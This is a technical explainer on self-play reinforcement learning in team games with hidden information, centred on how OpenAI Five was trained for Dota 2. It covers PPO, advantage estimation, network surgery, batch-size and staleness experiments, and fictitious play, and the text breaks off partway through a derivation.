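# Self-play reinforcement learning in team games with hidden information: Dota 2 and beyond

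## What makes a five-against-five game with hidden information hard to learn?

Self-play reinforcement learning trains a program by having it play against copies of itself and strengthening the behavior that leads to wins. The method has worked in two-player board games since the 1990s, when TD-Gammon learned backgammon. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi the same way. Team video games are harder because several players on each side must act together in real time, and neither side sees the whole field. The best-known attempt is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built to play Dota 2. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 under somewhat restricted rules.

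### The rules of Dota 2

Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, sets two teams of five against each other on a square map. Each team has a base in one corner containing a large building called the ancient. A team can win only by destroying the other team's ancient. The game has no time limit and lasts about 45 minutes on average.

Each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own abilities. Three paths called lanes connect the two bases. Computer-controlled fighters called creeps walk down the lanes in a steady stream and attack any enemy unit or building they meet. Towers along the lanes shoot nearby enemies, so a team has to fight past them to reach the ancient.

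Heroes grow stronger during the game by killing creeps and enemy heroes, which earns them experience and gold. Experience unlocks and improves abilities, and gold buys items that add further powers. Only the hero who lands the last blow on a creep gets its gold. A hero who dies loses some gold and sits out until a timer runs down. Early advantages therefore compound, and a team must keep deciding whether to gather gold, fight or attack buildings. It must also decide who gets the gold. Human teams usually direct it to one or two heroes and have the others protect them.

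Before play starts, the teams hold a draft, in which they take turns choosing heroes and, in some modes, banning them. No two players can have the same hero.

Each unit sees only a circle around itself, and trees and high ground can block part of that view. The fog of war hides any enemy that no friendly unit or building can see. According to the Dota 2 Wiki's *Vision* page, most heroes see 1,800 units of distance by day and 800 by night, so at night a hero sees about a fifth of the area it sees by day. Players can extend their vision by placing wards, small devices that reveal the area around them. Destroying an enemy tower removes the enemy's view of the ground around it.

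Valve also keeps changing the rules. Patch 7.42 in November 2026 raised every hero's base health from 120 to 200 and removed three items, according to 2game.info's *Dota 2に大型パッチ7.42 基本体力が200に増え、アイテム3つが消える* (2026), a Japanese news report. The patch notes list changes to 128 heroes. The game had 117 heroes when OpenAI Five played, and OpenAI Five could handle 17 of them.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the learning player is called an agent. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the function that turns what it has observed so far into probabilities over its actions. In modern systems a neural network computes this function, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters.

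The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, write this total, the return from step $t$ onward, as

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more a distant reward counts. A second function, the value function, estimates the return that the agent can expect from its present situation. It serves as a yardstick: when an action turns out better than the estimate, training makes that action more probable, and when it turns out worse, less probable.

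In self-play, the agent plays against current or earlier versions of itself. Both sides start by acting at random and improve together, so the agent always faces opponents near its own level and needs no human to practise against. OpenAI Five consisted of five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. OpenAI (2018) reported that in the system's first games the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. After the match with OG, OpenAI said the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months.

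### The size of the problem

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions for each hero in a 45-minute game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the paper on the finished system, compares this with chess and Go, which earlier programs had mastered.

| | Chess | Go | Dota 2, as OpenAI Five played it |
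|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a game | about 80 | about 150 | about 20,000 per hero |
| Values in one observation | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 16,000 |
| Available actions per decision | about 35 | about 250 | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero |
| Concealed from a player | nothing | nothing | enemies in the fog of war |

The 16,000 values replace the picture on a human player's screen. OpenAI fed the network lists of numbers, such as the position, health and speed of each of up to 189 units, because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing needed. The length of such a list depends on the encoding. OpenAI's 2018 post, which describes an earlier version of the system, gave 20,000 values for Dota 2, about 70 for a chess board and about 400 for a Go board.

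The action counts also overstate how many distinct choices a hero had. An action in OpenAI Five had a main part, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell, and up to three settings: which of 189 units to target, which of 81 nearby grid points to aim at, and which of the next four frames to act on. With at most 30 main actions, that makes 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations, most of them invalid at any given moment. In the games against OG, a hero had on average about eight main actions to choose from, and the 8,000 to 80,000 options came from combining these with different targets, places and timings. Many of these options must have been nearly interchangeable, which is rarely true of 35 legal chess moves.

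I think the number that matters more is the one for the whole team.

All five heroes on a team act at once. If each had even 8,000 options, a single program choosing for all of them would face 8,000⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, combinations at every step. OpenAI Five avoided this by having each copy of the network choose only for its own hero, but the five separate choices then have to fit together.

Long games also make it hard to tell which decisions mattered, a difficulty that researchers call credit assignment. OpenAI noted in 2018 that most single actions in Dota 2 have little effect, whereas almost every move in chess or Go is strategic. The final result of a Dota 2 game therefore carries very little information about any one action. With five heroes on a side, the learner must also work out whose actions led to the win.

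The discount factor shows how severe this is. Early in the 2018 training run, OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 0.998, which halves the weight of a reward for every 46 seconds of delay. A win 45 minutes away then counts for a few billionths of a billionth of its full value. OpenAI later raised $\gamma$ to 0.9997, for a half-life of five minutes, and the same win counts for about a five-hundredth. Even the 46-second half-life was long for the time. The paper that introduced PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI used, had used half-lives of at most half a second. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected such long games to require new kinds of algorithms.

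Berner and colleagues later tested how far ahead the method could usefully look. They measured this by the horizon,

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. Starting from a skilled agent trained at a horizon of 180 seconds, they continued training at several longer ones. The agents won more often as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank. That is good evidence that the algorithm can learn from consequences many minutes away once an agent already plays well. It does not show that a beginner could learn that way, and even a 12-minute horizon gives a win 45 minutes off only about 2% of its weight. OpenAI therefore also rewarded intermediate events such as gaining gold, as the next section explains.

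Searching ahead is little help in Dota 2, though it worked well for AlphaZero, which examined many possible continuations before each move. A chess or Go engine computes a move in nanoseconds, while Dota 2's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code and take milliseconds per frame to run. At one millisecond a frame, simulating a single 45-minute game takes about 80 seconds. Search also requires a known starting position, and in Dota 2 part of the position is hidden. OpenAI Five did not use search.

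### Two kinds of hidden information

The standard model of a game with several learning agents is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state once all players have acted, and a reward function for each player. Li and colleagues separate competitive games, in which the players' rewards sum to zero, from cooperative ones, in which all players share one reward. Dota 2 is both. If players 1 to 5 form one team and players 6 to 10 the other, their payoffs $u$ satisfy

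$$u_1 = \dots = u_5 = -u_6 = \dots = -u_{10}$$

with $u_1 = 1$ if the first team wins and $-1$ if it loses. Because teammates share a payoff, they have no conflict of interest. When they fail each other, the cause is lack of skill, or one of them not knowing what another knew or was about to do.

The fog of war also hides part of the state $s$ from each player. Player $i$ sees only an observation $o_i$ that depends on $s$. Game theorists call this imperfect information. A policy therefore has to use the history of observations, not just the latest one. For example, an enemy who walked into the trees ten seconds ago is probably still near them, even if the latest observation doesn't show the enemy.

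Information can be hidden between the teams or within a team. A fact is hidden between the teams if one team could not recover it even by pooling all five members' observations. It is hidden within a team if one member can see it and another cannot. Two-player poker hides information only between opponents, while bridge also hides it between partners, who cannot see each other's cards.

Much of what each team does in Dota 2 is hidden from the other. When an enemy hero disappeared into the fog, OpenAI Five kept receiving the last values it had seen for that hero, along with the time since the sighting. For Roshan, a powerful monster that returns some time after a team kills it, the network received only the earliest and latest times at which Roshan could reappear. If all five enemy heroes have been out of sight for half a minute, they may be gathering gold on their own side of the map or waiting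 together in ambush. These situations call for different actions but look the same to the agent, so it has to judge from earlier sightings and from how opponents tend to play.

Dota 2's rules hide little information between teammates, who share all vision, including what their creeps and buildings see, according to the Dota 2 Wiki. The five copies of the network therefore received nearly identical observations, which differed only in details such as each unit's distance from the copy's own hero, the terrain around that hero, and the copy's own previous action. A teammate could work out most of these from the shared map. But a copy could not observe another's memory of the game so far or its next action, and the copies had no channel for sending messages, so each was uncertain about its teammates' intentions.

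Human teammates in Dota 2 have access to the same information, but each person has to move the view around the map and click on units to learn their details. They therefore look at different parts of the information and talk to share what they see. Each copy in OpenAI Five received all of the information at every step, so OpenAI Five's teamwork is evidence about coordination among players who know the same things. The copies never had to learn to tell each other what they knew through their actions, as bridge partners do when they bid and play.

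## How was OpenAI Five trained?

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five by having copies of one network play Dota 2 against each other. A learning algorithm used the records of those games to adjust the network's parameters, and the adjusted network then played more games. The algorithm already existed, and OpenAI wrote after the match with OG that most of its research effort had gone into running it at a large enough scale.

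### From a game to a new version of the network

The training loop used CPUs to run the games, one group of GPUs to choose the heroes' actions, another group of GPUs to do the learning, and a central store, called the controller, to hold the latest parameters. Berner and colleagues describe in detail how data moved between them.

During training, CPUs ran the games and sent each hero's observations to GPUs, which processed them in batches of about 60. For each observation, a GPU computed the probability of every available action, sampled one and sent it back. The game did not wait for the reply, so each action responded to the observation from one decision earlier. OpenAI ran the games at about half their normal speed because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many.

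The CPU collects 256 decisions, or 34 seconds of game time, and sends this segment to a learning GPU while the game continues. The segment consists of 16 samples of 16 consecutive decisions each, which the GPU adds to its experience buffer of up to 4,096 samples.

For each learning step, each learning GPU draws 120 samples at random from its buffer, each covering 16 moments of play. It then computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the training objective. The GPUs average their gradients and all make the same small change to the parameters. With 1,536 GPUs, the most OpenAI used, one step draws on 120 × 16 × 1,536 = 2,949,120 moments of play, each with five heroes acting.

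After 32 such steps, the learning GPUs send a new version of the parameters to the controller. The action-choosing GPUs check the controller often and switch to the new version, even in the middle of a game. The whole process, from the attack on the tower to its tiny effect on how every hero plays, takes one to two minutes. The latest version plays itself in 80% of games and an older version in the other 20%.

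### Estimating how good an action was

To learn from the attack, the algorithm must estimate how much better or worse the attack turned out than what the policy would usually have done. This difference is the action's advantage.

The raw material is the reward. OpenAI Five received 5 points for winning and further rewards along the way for events such as gaining gold or damaging a building. The second ingredient is the value function $V$, which estimates the return from the present situation. Write $h_t$ for everything the hero has observed up to step $t$. The surprise at step $t$ is then

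$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

If the estimate was 1.0 before the attack, the attack brought a reward of 0.1, and the estimate afterwards is 1.2, then $\delta_t$ is about 0.3, which means things went better than expected.

A single surprise is a poor measure when $V$ is inaccurate, as it is early in training. The alternative is to add up all the rewards that actually followed, but then the result also reflects everything else that happened in the game. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a compromise that adds up later surprises with shrinking weights:

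$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is the single surprise. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the full sum of discounted rewards minus the value estimate, which is very noisy but has no systematic error from $V$.

OpenAI Five used $\lambda = 0.95$, which gives the surprises a typical reach of $1/(1-\lambda) = 20$ decisions, or 2.7 seconds. Segments of 256 decisions were therefore long enough that cutting the sum off at the end of a segment loses almost nothing, except for actions near the end, which rely more on $V$. Credit for distant events comes almost entirely through the value function. After 13 seconds a surprise has only about 0.6% of its weight, so if the tower falls a minute later, the attack gets credit only to the extent that $V$ rose soon after the attack. Learning to plan minutes ahead therefore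 required good value estimates.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much future rewards count toward $V$. A reward one horizon away (the $H = T/(1-\gamma)$ defined earlier) counts for about 37% of its full value. OpenAI raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during the main run and mostly used 180 seconds in its smaller experiments.

| | $H$ = 180 seconds | $H$ = 840 seconds |
|---|---|---|
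| $\gamma = 1 - T/H$ | 0.99926 | 0.99984 |
| Horizon in decisions | 1,350 | 6,300 |
| Weight of a reward 10 minutes away | 3.6% | 49% |
| Weight of a win 45 minutes away | 0.00003% | 4% |

With a time horizon of 180 seconds, an opening move gets practically no credit for the win, so the agent learns early play from the intermediate rewards. With a horizon of 840 seconds, opening moves start to get some credit for the win.

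### Proximal policy optimization

The simplest way to use the advantage is to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This works for small changes to the policy. But the advantages come from data the old policy generated, so they no longer apply if an update changes the policy too much. A single bad update can then ruin a skilled agent, which goes on to generate bad training data.

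Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, removes the incentive for large moves. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the action $a_t$ that the agent took,

$$w_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The algorithm then maximizes the average over the batch of

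$$\min\big(w_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. OpenAI Five used $\epsilon = 0.2$ throughout.

Suppose the old policy attacked the tower with probability 10%. If the advantage is positive, the objective grows until the probability reaches 12% and then stays flat. If the advantage is negative, it grows until the probability falls to 8%. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If an update from other samples has cut the probability of a good action to 5%, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up. Other samples can raise the probability past 12%, but the gradient from a good action's own sample is zero beyond that point.

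The objective has two more terms. One trains the value function by penalizing its squared error. The other, the entropy bonus, rewards the policy for keeping its choices somewhat random, so that it continues to explore. OpenAI set the bonus's weight to 0.01 and later lowered it to 0.001. In early training, 0.01 worked best, a weight of zero slowed learning without stopping it, and higher weights made the heroes' actions too random.

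Schulman and his co-authors tested the clip on seven simulated robots, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. Without any limit on the updates, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ it was 0.82, and with 0.1 and 0.3 it was 0.76 and 0.70. Those runs lasted one million steps, about as much experience as OpenAI Five used for a single gradient step, and did not show that PPO would work for Dota 2. Early in the project, OpenAI also considered Q-learning, evolutionary methods and other policy-gradient algorithms, and chose PPO because it was the first to show any progress.

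### The network

The final network had 158,502,815 parameters. Its first part turned the roughly 16,000 input values into one vector, using the same parameters for similar inputs, such as the items of different heroes. The vector then went into an LSTM, a layer with a memory that it updates at every step, which let the policy use past observations as well as the current one. The LSTM had 4,096 units and contained 84% of the parameters.

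During training, the gradient runs back through only the 16 decisions of a sample, or 2.1 seconds of play. The network's memory persists for the whole game, but training never directly rewards the network for storing something that becomes useful half a minute later. The network could learn to do this only indirectly, for instance because remembering an enemy's position improves the value estimate almost at once.

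Each of the five copies also receives a description of its hero, which is the main reason they act differently. The copies' computations connect at only one point, before the LSTM. There, the network compares the same quarter of each copy's vector, entry by entry, and gives all five copies the largest values. Each copy therefore gets some information specific to its teammates' current observations, but not their memories or upcoming actions. OpenAI never tested whether this connection helped.

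Several outputs, called heads, read the LSTM's memory. One chooses the main action, and others choose its settings, which are the target unit, the grid point (called the offset) and the delay. Teleporting has its own target head because it is rare and used for moving across the map, not fighting. In a shared head, the learning signal from the far more common combat actions would have overwhelmed the signal from teleporting. When an action did not use a setting, OpenAI left that setting out of the gradient. The delay head proved useless because the agent never learned to time actions within the four frames, and acting on the first frame was better. The value estimate $V$ is also computed from the LSTM's memory.

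OpenAI settled much of this design from early trials or for historical reasons, without testing alternatives at full scale. Hilton, Tang and Schulman later studied network size in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), training agents for one-against-one Dota 2 with LSTMs of 8 to 4,096 units. The best network size grew roughly as the 0.76th power of the training computation, so with ten times the computation, the best network was nearly six times as large. They regard the exponent as uncertain, but the result fits OpenAI's decision in August 2018 to double the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units for what became a much longer run.

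### Scale and cost

OpenAI Five trained from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019. Actual training took 180 days of that period, and some of the rest went to restarts and abandoned changes. The table compares this run with Rerun, a later run, and with the setup for OpenAI's small experiments.

| | Small experiments | Rerun | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning GPUs | 64 | 512 | 480 to 1,536 |
| Action-choosing GPUs | 64 | 512 | 500 to 1,440 |
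| CPUs running games | 6,400 | 51,200 | 80,000 to 172,800 |
| Time steps in a batch | 122,880 | 983,040 | 983,040 to 3,145,728 |

By the day of the match with OG, the run had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, so the total is about 7 × 10²² operations. Compared with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, OpenAI Five used batches 50 to 150 times larger, a network 20 times larger and 25 times as much training time.

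The figure of 770 understates the resources used because it counts only the GPUs used for learning. Those GPUs made up about 30% of the spending, while choosing actions took 30%, running the games 30%, and everything else 10%. The figure also leaves out preliminary experiments and failed attempts.

OpenAI attributed its victory to computation. An earlier version had lost two games to professionals in August 2018, and the final version, trained with eight times the computation, beat it in 99.9% of games. This comparison does not isolate the effect of training time, because between the two versions OpenAI also more than tripled the number of parameters, added observations and actions, and adjusted the training settings.

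### Surgery: changing the network without starting over

Valve released new versions of Dota 2 during those ten months, and OpenAI kept adding items, observations and actions. Each change would normally mean training a new network from scratch. OpenAI instead modified the trained network to fit the new setup and play as well as before, then continued training. It called this surgery and did it more than twenty times, about once every two weeks. The last major surgery was on April 5, 2019, when OpenAI moved to version 7.21 of the game, eight days before the match with OG.

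When only the network changes, the goal is exact. The new policy $\hat\pi$ should give the same action probabilities as the old one for every observation $o$:

$$\hat\pi(o) = \pi(o) \quad \text{for all } o$$

Take two successive layers, $y = W_1x + B_1$ and $z = W_2y + B_2$, and suppose OpenAI wants to add units to $y$. Random weights everywhere would send noise through the network and ruin its play. The solution is to give the new units random incoming weights and zero outgoing ones:

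$$\hat W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 \\ \text{random} \end{bmatrix}, \quad \hat B_1 = \begin{bmatrix} B_1 \\ \text{random} \end{bmatrix}, \quad \hat W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} W_2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The next layer multiplies the new units' outputs by zero, so $\hat z = z$ and the policy has not changed. Training can then change these zero weights wherever a new unit turns out to be useful. The incoming weights must be random because if they were also zero, every new unit would output zero, the gradients for both sets of weights would vanish, and the units would never learn.

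OpenAI used the same method to add observations. When it gave the network three new numbers, the times until certain creeps and bonuses next appeared, it extended the first weight matrix with zeros, $\hat W = [\,W \;\; 0\,]$, so the new inputs initially had no effect on the network's output.

OpenAI could not exactly preserve the network's behavior through every change. An LSTM feeds its output back into itself, so OpenAI could not separate old units from new ones when it doubled the layer's size. It set the new weights to small random values, as large as it could make them without a measurable loss of skill.

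OpenAI introduced changes to the game gradually. It applied each change to a few training games at first and slowly raised the share to 100%, going back whenever the agent's rating fell. Buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero at once, is an example of why this was needed. OpenAI had controlled buyback with a fixed script and then handed the decision to the network. The network was worse at it than the script, and in games full of misused buybacks the agent began to change its whole strategy.

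After each operation, OpenAI also kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, at zero for several hours so that the running averages in the update rule could adjust and new games could fill the buffers.

Surgery left obsolete inputs in the network, fixed at constant values, because OpenAI had no good way to remove parts of a network. One team member discovered by accident that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against its unaltered self. Those parameters no longer depended on anything in the game, and training could have made an equivalent change by adjusting other parameters. OpenAI could not explain why training had not done so.

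### Rerun

To measure how surgery had affected the resources needed for training, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from random parameters, using the final network architecture and the final version of the game from the start. Training lasted from May 18 to July 12, 2019 and used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used. Rerun eventually won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

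Surgery saves time when a project's setup keeps changing. Twenty fresh runs of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of ten, although OpenAI would surely have made fewer changes if each had required a new run. Surgery also let the team test features that matter only at a high level of play. But the network that had gone through surgery reached a lower level than the one that had not.

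It is less clear whether surgery itself was to blame. OpenAI Five's training also involved months of experiments with its settings, including some frantic changes to the learning rate just before its August 2018 matches. Rerun followed a simple schedule, based on lessons from the first run, that changed only four settings. The one-fifth figure is therefore the compute needed by someone who already knows how to do the training.

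Rerun also showed that the order of changes can matter. One item, the Divine Rapier, falls to the ground when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up. When OpenAI included it from the start, the agents' skill sometimes kept falling once they began to use it, and recovered only after OpenAI banned the item. In the original run, OpenAI had added the Rapier late and had no such trouble. OpenAI suspects that the item made rewards too erratic for the value function to learn while each hero still received mostly its own reward rather than an equal share of the team's.

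### What determined the speed of learning

Berner and colleagues also varied parts of the training system one at a time. Full-size runs were too expensive, so most of these experiments lasted about a week and used batches an eighth the size of Rerun's. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating computed from game results. On their scale, a random player has a rating of 0, and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games. A simple scripted player rates about 105, and the version that beat OG rates 254. The experiments compared how many network versions each setup needed to reach ratings between 100 and 175, so they cover only the early part of training. The ratings of four identical runs differed by about 2 points.

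Larger batches sped up learning across the whole range tested. With Rerun's batch size, eight times the baseline, the agent reached a rating of 175 in 2.5 times fewer versions. Training this way is faster but costs about three times as much, since it uses eight times the machines for 1/2.5 of the time. OpenAI had hoped for a speedup proportional to batch size.

The hope came from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, who worked with the OpenAI Dota team. A gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the true gradient. Averaging over more data removes noise, which helps until little noise is left. The turning point is roughly the noise scale,

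$$B_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

where $G$ is the true gradient and $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the gradient from a single example. In their model the number of learning steps needed is proportional to $1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B$ for a batch of size $B$. For five-against-five Dota 2 they measured a noise scale of at least 10 million, which would make even OpenAI's largest batches worthwhile.

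The two findings are compatible because the noise scale grows as an agent improves. Putting the 2.5-fold speedup into the formula gives an early noise scale of only about 270,000 time steps. This estimate is rough because OpenAI did not adjust the learning rate for each batch size, which probably made the large batches less effective. The speedup did grow with the agent's rating, as the theory predicts. Similarly, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found that the best batch size rose steadily with total training computation in two much simpler single-player games, roughly doubling for a tenfold increase in computation.

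**Stale data.** A sample's staleness is the number of versions between the network that generated it and the network being trained on it. In an early design, the CPUs sent data only after a whole game, which could take two hours, and the resulting gradients were often useless or harmful. The final system therefore sent 34-second segments. To measure the effect of staleness, Berner and colleagues made the CPUs hold finished segments in a queue. A delay of about eight versions, only minutes in a run of months, slowed learning considerably. The final system aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1.

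Designers of language-model training systems now face the same problem, because these systems also generate data and learn at the same time. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems and found that older data slowed early learning, most clearly when they allowed a lag of eight versions. This lag matches OpenAI Five's only by coincidence, since a version was one update in their study and 32 gradient steps in OpenAI Five. *DORA* (2026), a system for training language models, sets a fixed upper limit on the lag.

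**Reusing data.** Sample reuse is the average number of times that the learning GPUs use each sample. Berner and colleagues raised it by running games on fewer machines while keeping the learning GPUs the same. Using samples two or three times made learning about twice as slow. With an eighth of the game machines, reuse rose to about 6.3, and the agent got stuck below a rating of 75, worse than the scripted player. Some of this harm may come from the smaller variety of games, because fewer machines also ran fewer games at once. The result is still striking because Schulman and his co-authors designed PPO so that an agent could learn from each batch several times. Overfitting is the usual explanation, and *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) cites several later studies in which repeated training on one batch caused it.

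OpenAI also tested the ideal case, a synchronous run that learned only from the current version's data and used each sample at most once. It learned about as much per version as the normal system but took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150, because machines spent time waiting for each other.

In the horizon experiment described earlier, the only one that started from a skilled agent, horizons of 6 to 12 minutes worked best. Rerun overtook OpenAI Five with a horizon of 6 minutes, less than half of the 14 minutes that OpenAI Five had reached, which suggests that horizons longer than 6 minutes were not essential.

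## Why does playing against itself produce strong play, and when does it fail?

OpenAI Five learned only from games against its current and earlier versions, so the choice of opponents limited what it could learn. An opponent that improves along with the learner is a large advantage. But a learner that plays only itself can cycle through the same strategies without improving, or never encounter a strategy that beats it.

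### An opponent that keeps pace

The Elo model, which chess uses to rate players, shows why the opponent's strength matters. It gives each player $v$ a strength $f(v)$ and sets the probability that $v$ beats $w$ to

$$P = \sigma\big(f(v) - f(w)\big), \quad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A learner improves by finding which small changes raise its chance of winning. In this model, the effect of a small gain in strength on that chance is $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 for an even match but about 0.01 for a learner that already wins 99% of its games, which makes the learning signal 25 times weaker. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues use this argument in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) to explain why training against a fixed opponent stalls once the learner has outgrown it. Self-play keeps the games close at every stage. Researchers call this an automatic curriculum because nobody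 has to design the sequence of opponents.

The curriculum still can't start without a first win. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a two-player strategy game in which each side expands over a grid under fog of war and tries to capture the other's base. Under the official rules, the bases are at least 17 steps apart, and random play at that distance almost never ended in a capture. Straka and colleagues therefore started with bases 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the gap in stages. OpenAI Five overcame the same problem with rewards for gold and other intermediate events.

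### Skill and cycles

Self-play makes steady progress if a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. Games with this property are called transitive. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a game that isn't transitive.

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the probability that $v$ beats $w$, minus one half. In a purely transitive game, $\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$, so a single rating $f$ for each player determines the odds of every matchup. In a purely cyclic game, each player's $\phi$ averages to zero over all opponents, so any advantage over some opponents is balanced by an equal disadvantage against others.

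Suppose a training run produces three versions with these win rates:

| | Against version 1 | Against version 2 | Against version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Version 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Version 3 | 40% | 75% | 50% |

Each new version beats the previous one in 75% of games, but version 3 loses to version 1. The row averages are 45%, 50% and 55%, so skill adds only 5 points per version. The other 20 points above an even 50% come from the cycle. Against version 1, version 3 has a 10-point advantage in skill, but the cycle lowers its win rate by 20 points.

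Cycles often arise when players move at the same time or cannot see each other's choices, because each player must commit to a plan without knowing what the opponent will do. Dota 2 meets these conditions, so cycles could arise there. Berner and colleagues report that early versions of OpenAI Five favored large group fights over gathering gold. These versions won in under 20 minutes if they got ahead, but fell far behind against teams that avoided early fights.

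Balduzzi and colleagues also tested self-play in two games with a large cyclic part. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides a limited army among several battlefields, and the other was a variant of it suited to gradient-based learning. In both games, methods that trained each new agent against a mixture of earlier ones greatly outperformed plain self-play. A Dota 2 team faces a similar choice when it divides five heroes among three lanes, although fighting skill probably counts for far more in Dota 2 than in Blotto.

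### Answering the average

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best response to its latest version cycles endlessly through rock, paper, and scissors. Each version always beats the one before it, but none is better overall than the first.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, has the learner play the best response to the average of all its past versions instead of only the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock plays paper for the next two rounds. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors are equally good. If the learner settles such ties by switching, it then plays three scissors, three rocks, three papers and so on. After 900 rounds it has played rock 301 times, paper 299 times and scissors 300 times. Its current move still cycles, but the average of its moves approaches one third each, which is the best possible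 strategy.

Game theorists measure the difference with exploitability. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of policies $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$ as

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

where $J$ is player 1's expected payoff. This is what a perfectly prepared opponent earns on average when it plays each side half the time. If a win pays 1 and a loss −1, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. The average after 900 rounds has an exploitability of 1/900. A pair with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium, and a player who follows it at least breaks even on average against anyone.

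In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the average policy in fictitious play falls to zero as the rounds go on. Two other methods have similar guarantees. Double oracle trains each new policy against an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones instead of their plain average. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) tracks how much better each alternative would have done at every decision point, and shifts probability toward the ones that would have done better.

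Much of this theory does not carry over to large neural systems. The proofs for fictitious play and double oracle assume an exact best response at every round, whereas reinforcement learning finds an approximate one. Each round is also a whole training run, which for Dota 2 might take as much compute as Rerun. The guarantees of all three methods apply to a mixture of many policies, but developers usually deploy only the last one. Playing the mixture would mean keeping the old policies and drawing one at random before each game. The proofs also treat each side as one player, but five copies of a network choose separately, so teams need their own notion of equilibrium, which a later section covers.

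### How OpenAI Five chose its past opponents

OpenAI Five used the idea of fictitious play but lacked its guarantee. It played 20% of its training games against past versions of itself to prevent what Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to handle a wide variety of opponents because a narrow strategy is enough to beat its immediate predecessor. Unlike fictitious play, it trained and deployed only the latest policy.

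Every ten iterations, OpenAI added the current version to the pool of past opponents. Each version $i$ had a score $q_i$, and the system drew it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

A new version started with the highest score in the pool. When the learner lost to a past version, nothing changed. When it won, the version's score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

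Here $N$ is the number of versions in the pool and $\eta = 0.01$.

The division by $p_i$ makes the rule fair to versions that the system rarely draws. Let $w_i$ be the learner's win rate against version $i$. In any one game against a past opponent, the system picks version $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the learner then wins with probability $w_i$. The expected fall in the score is therefore

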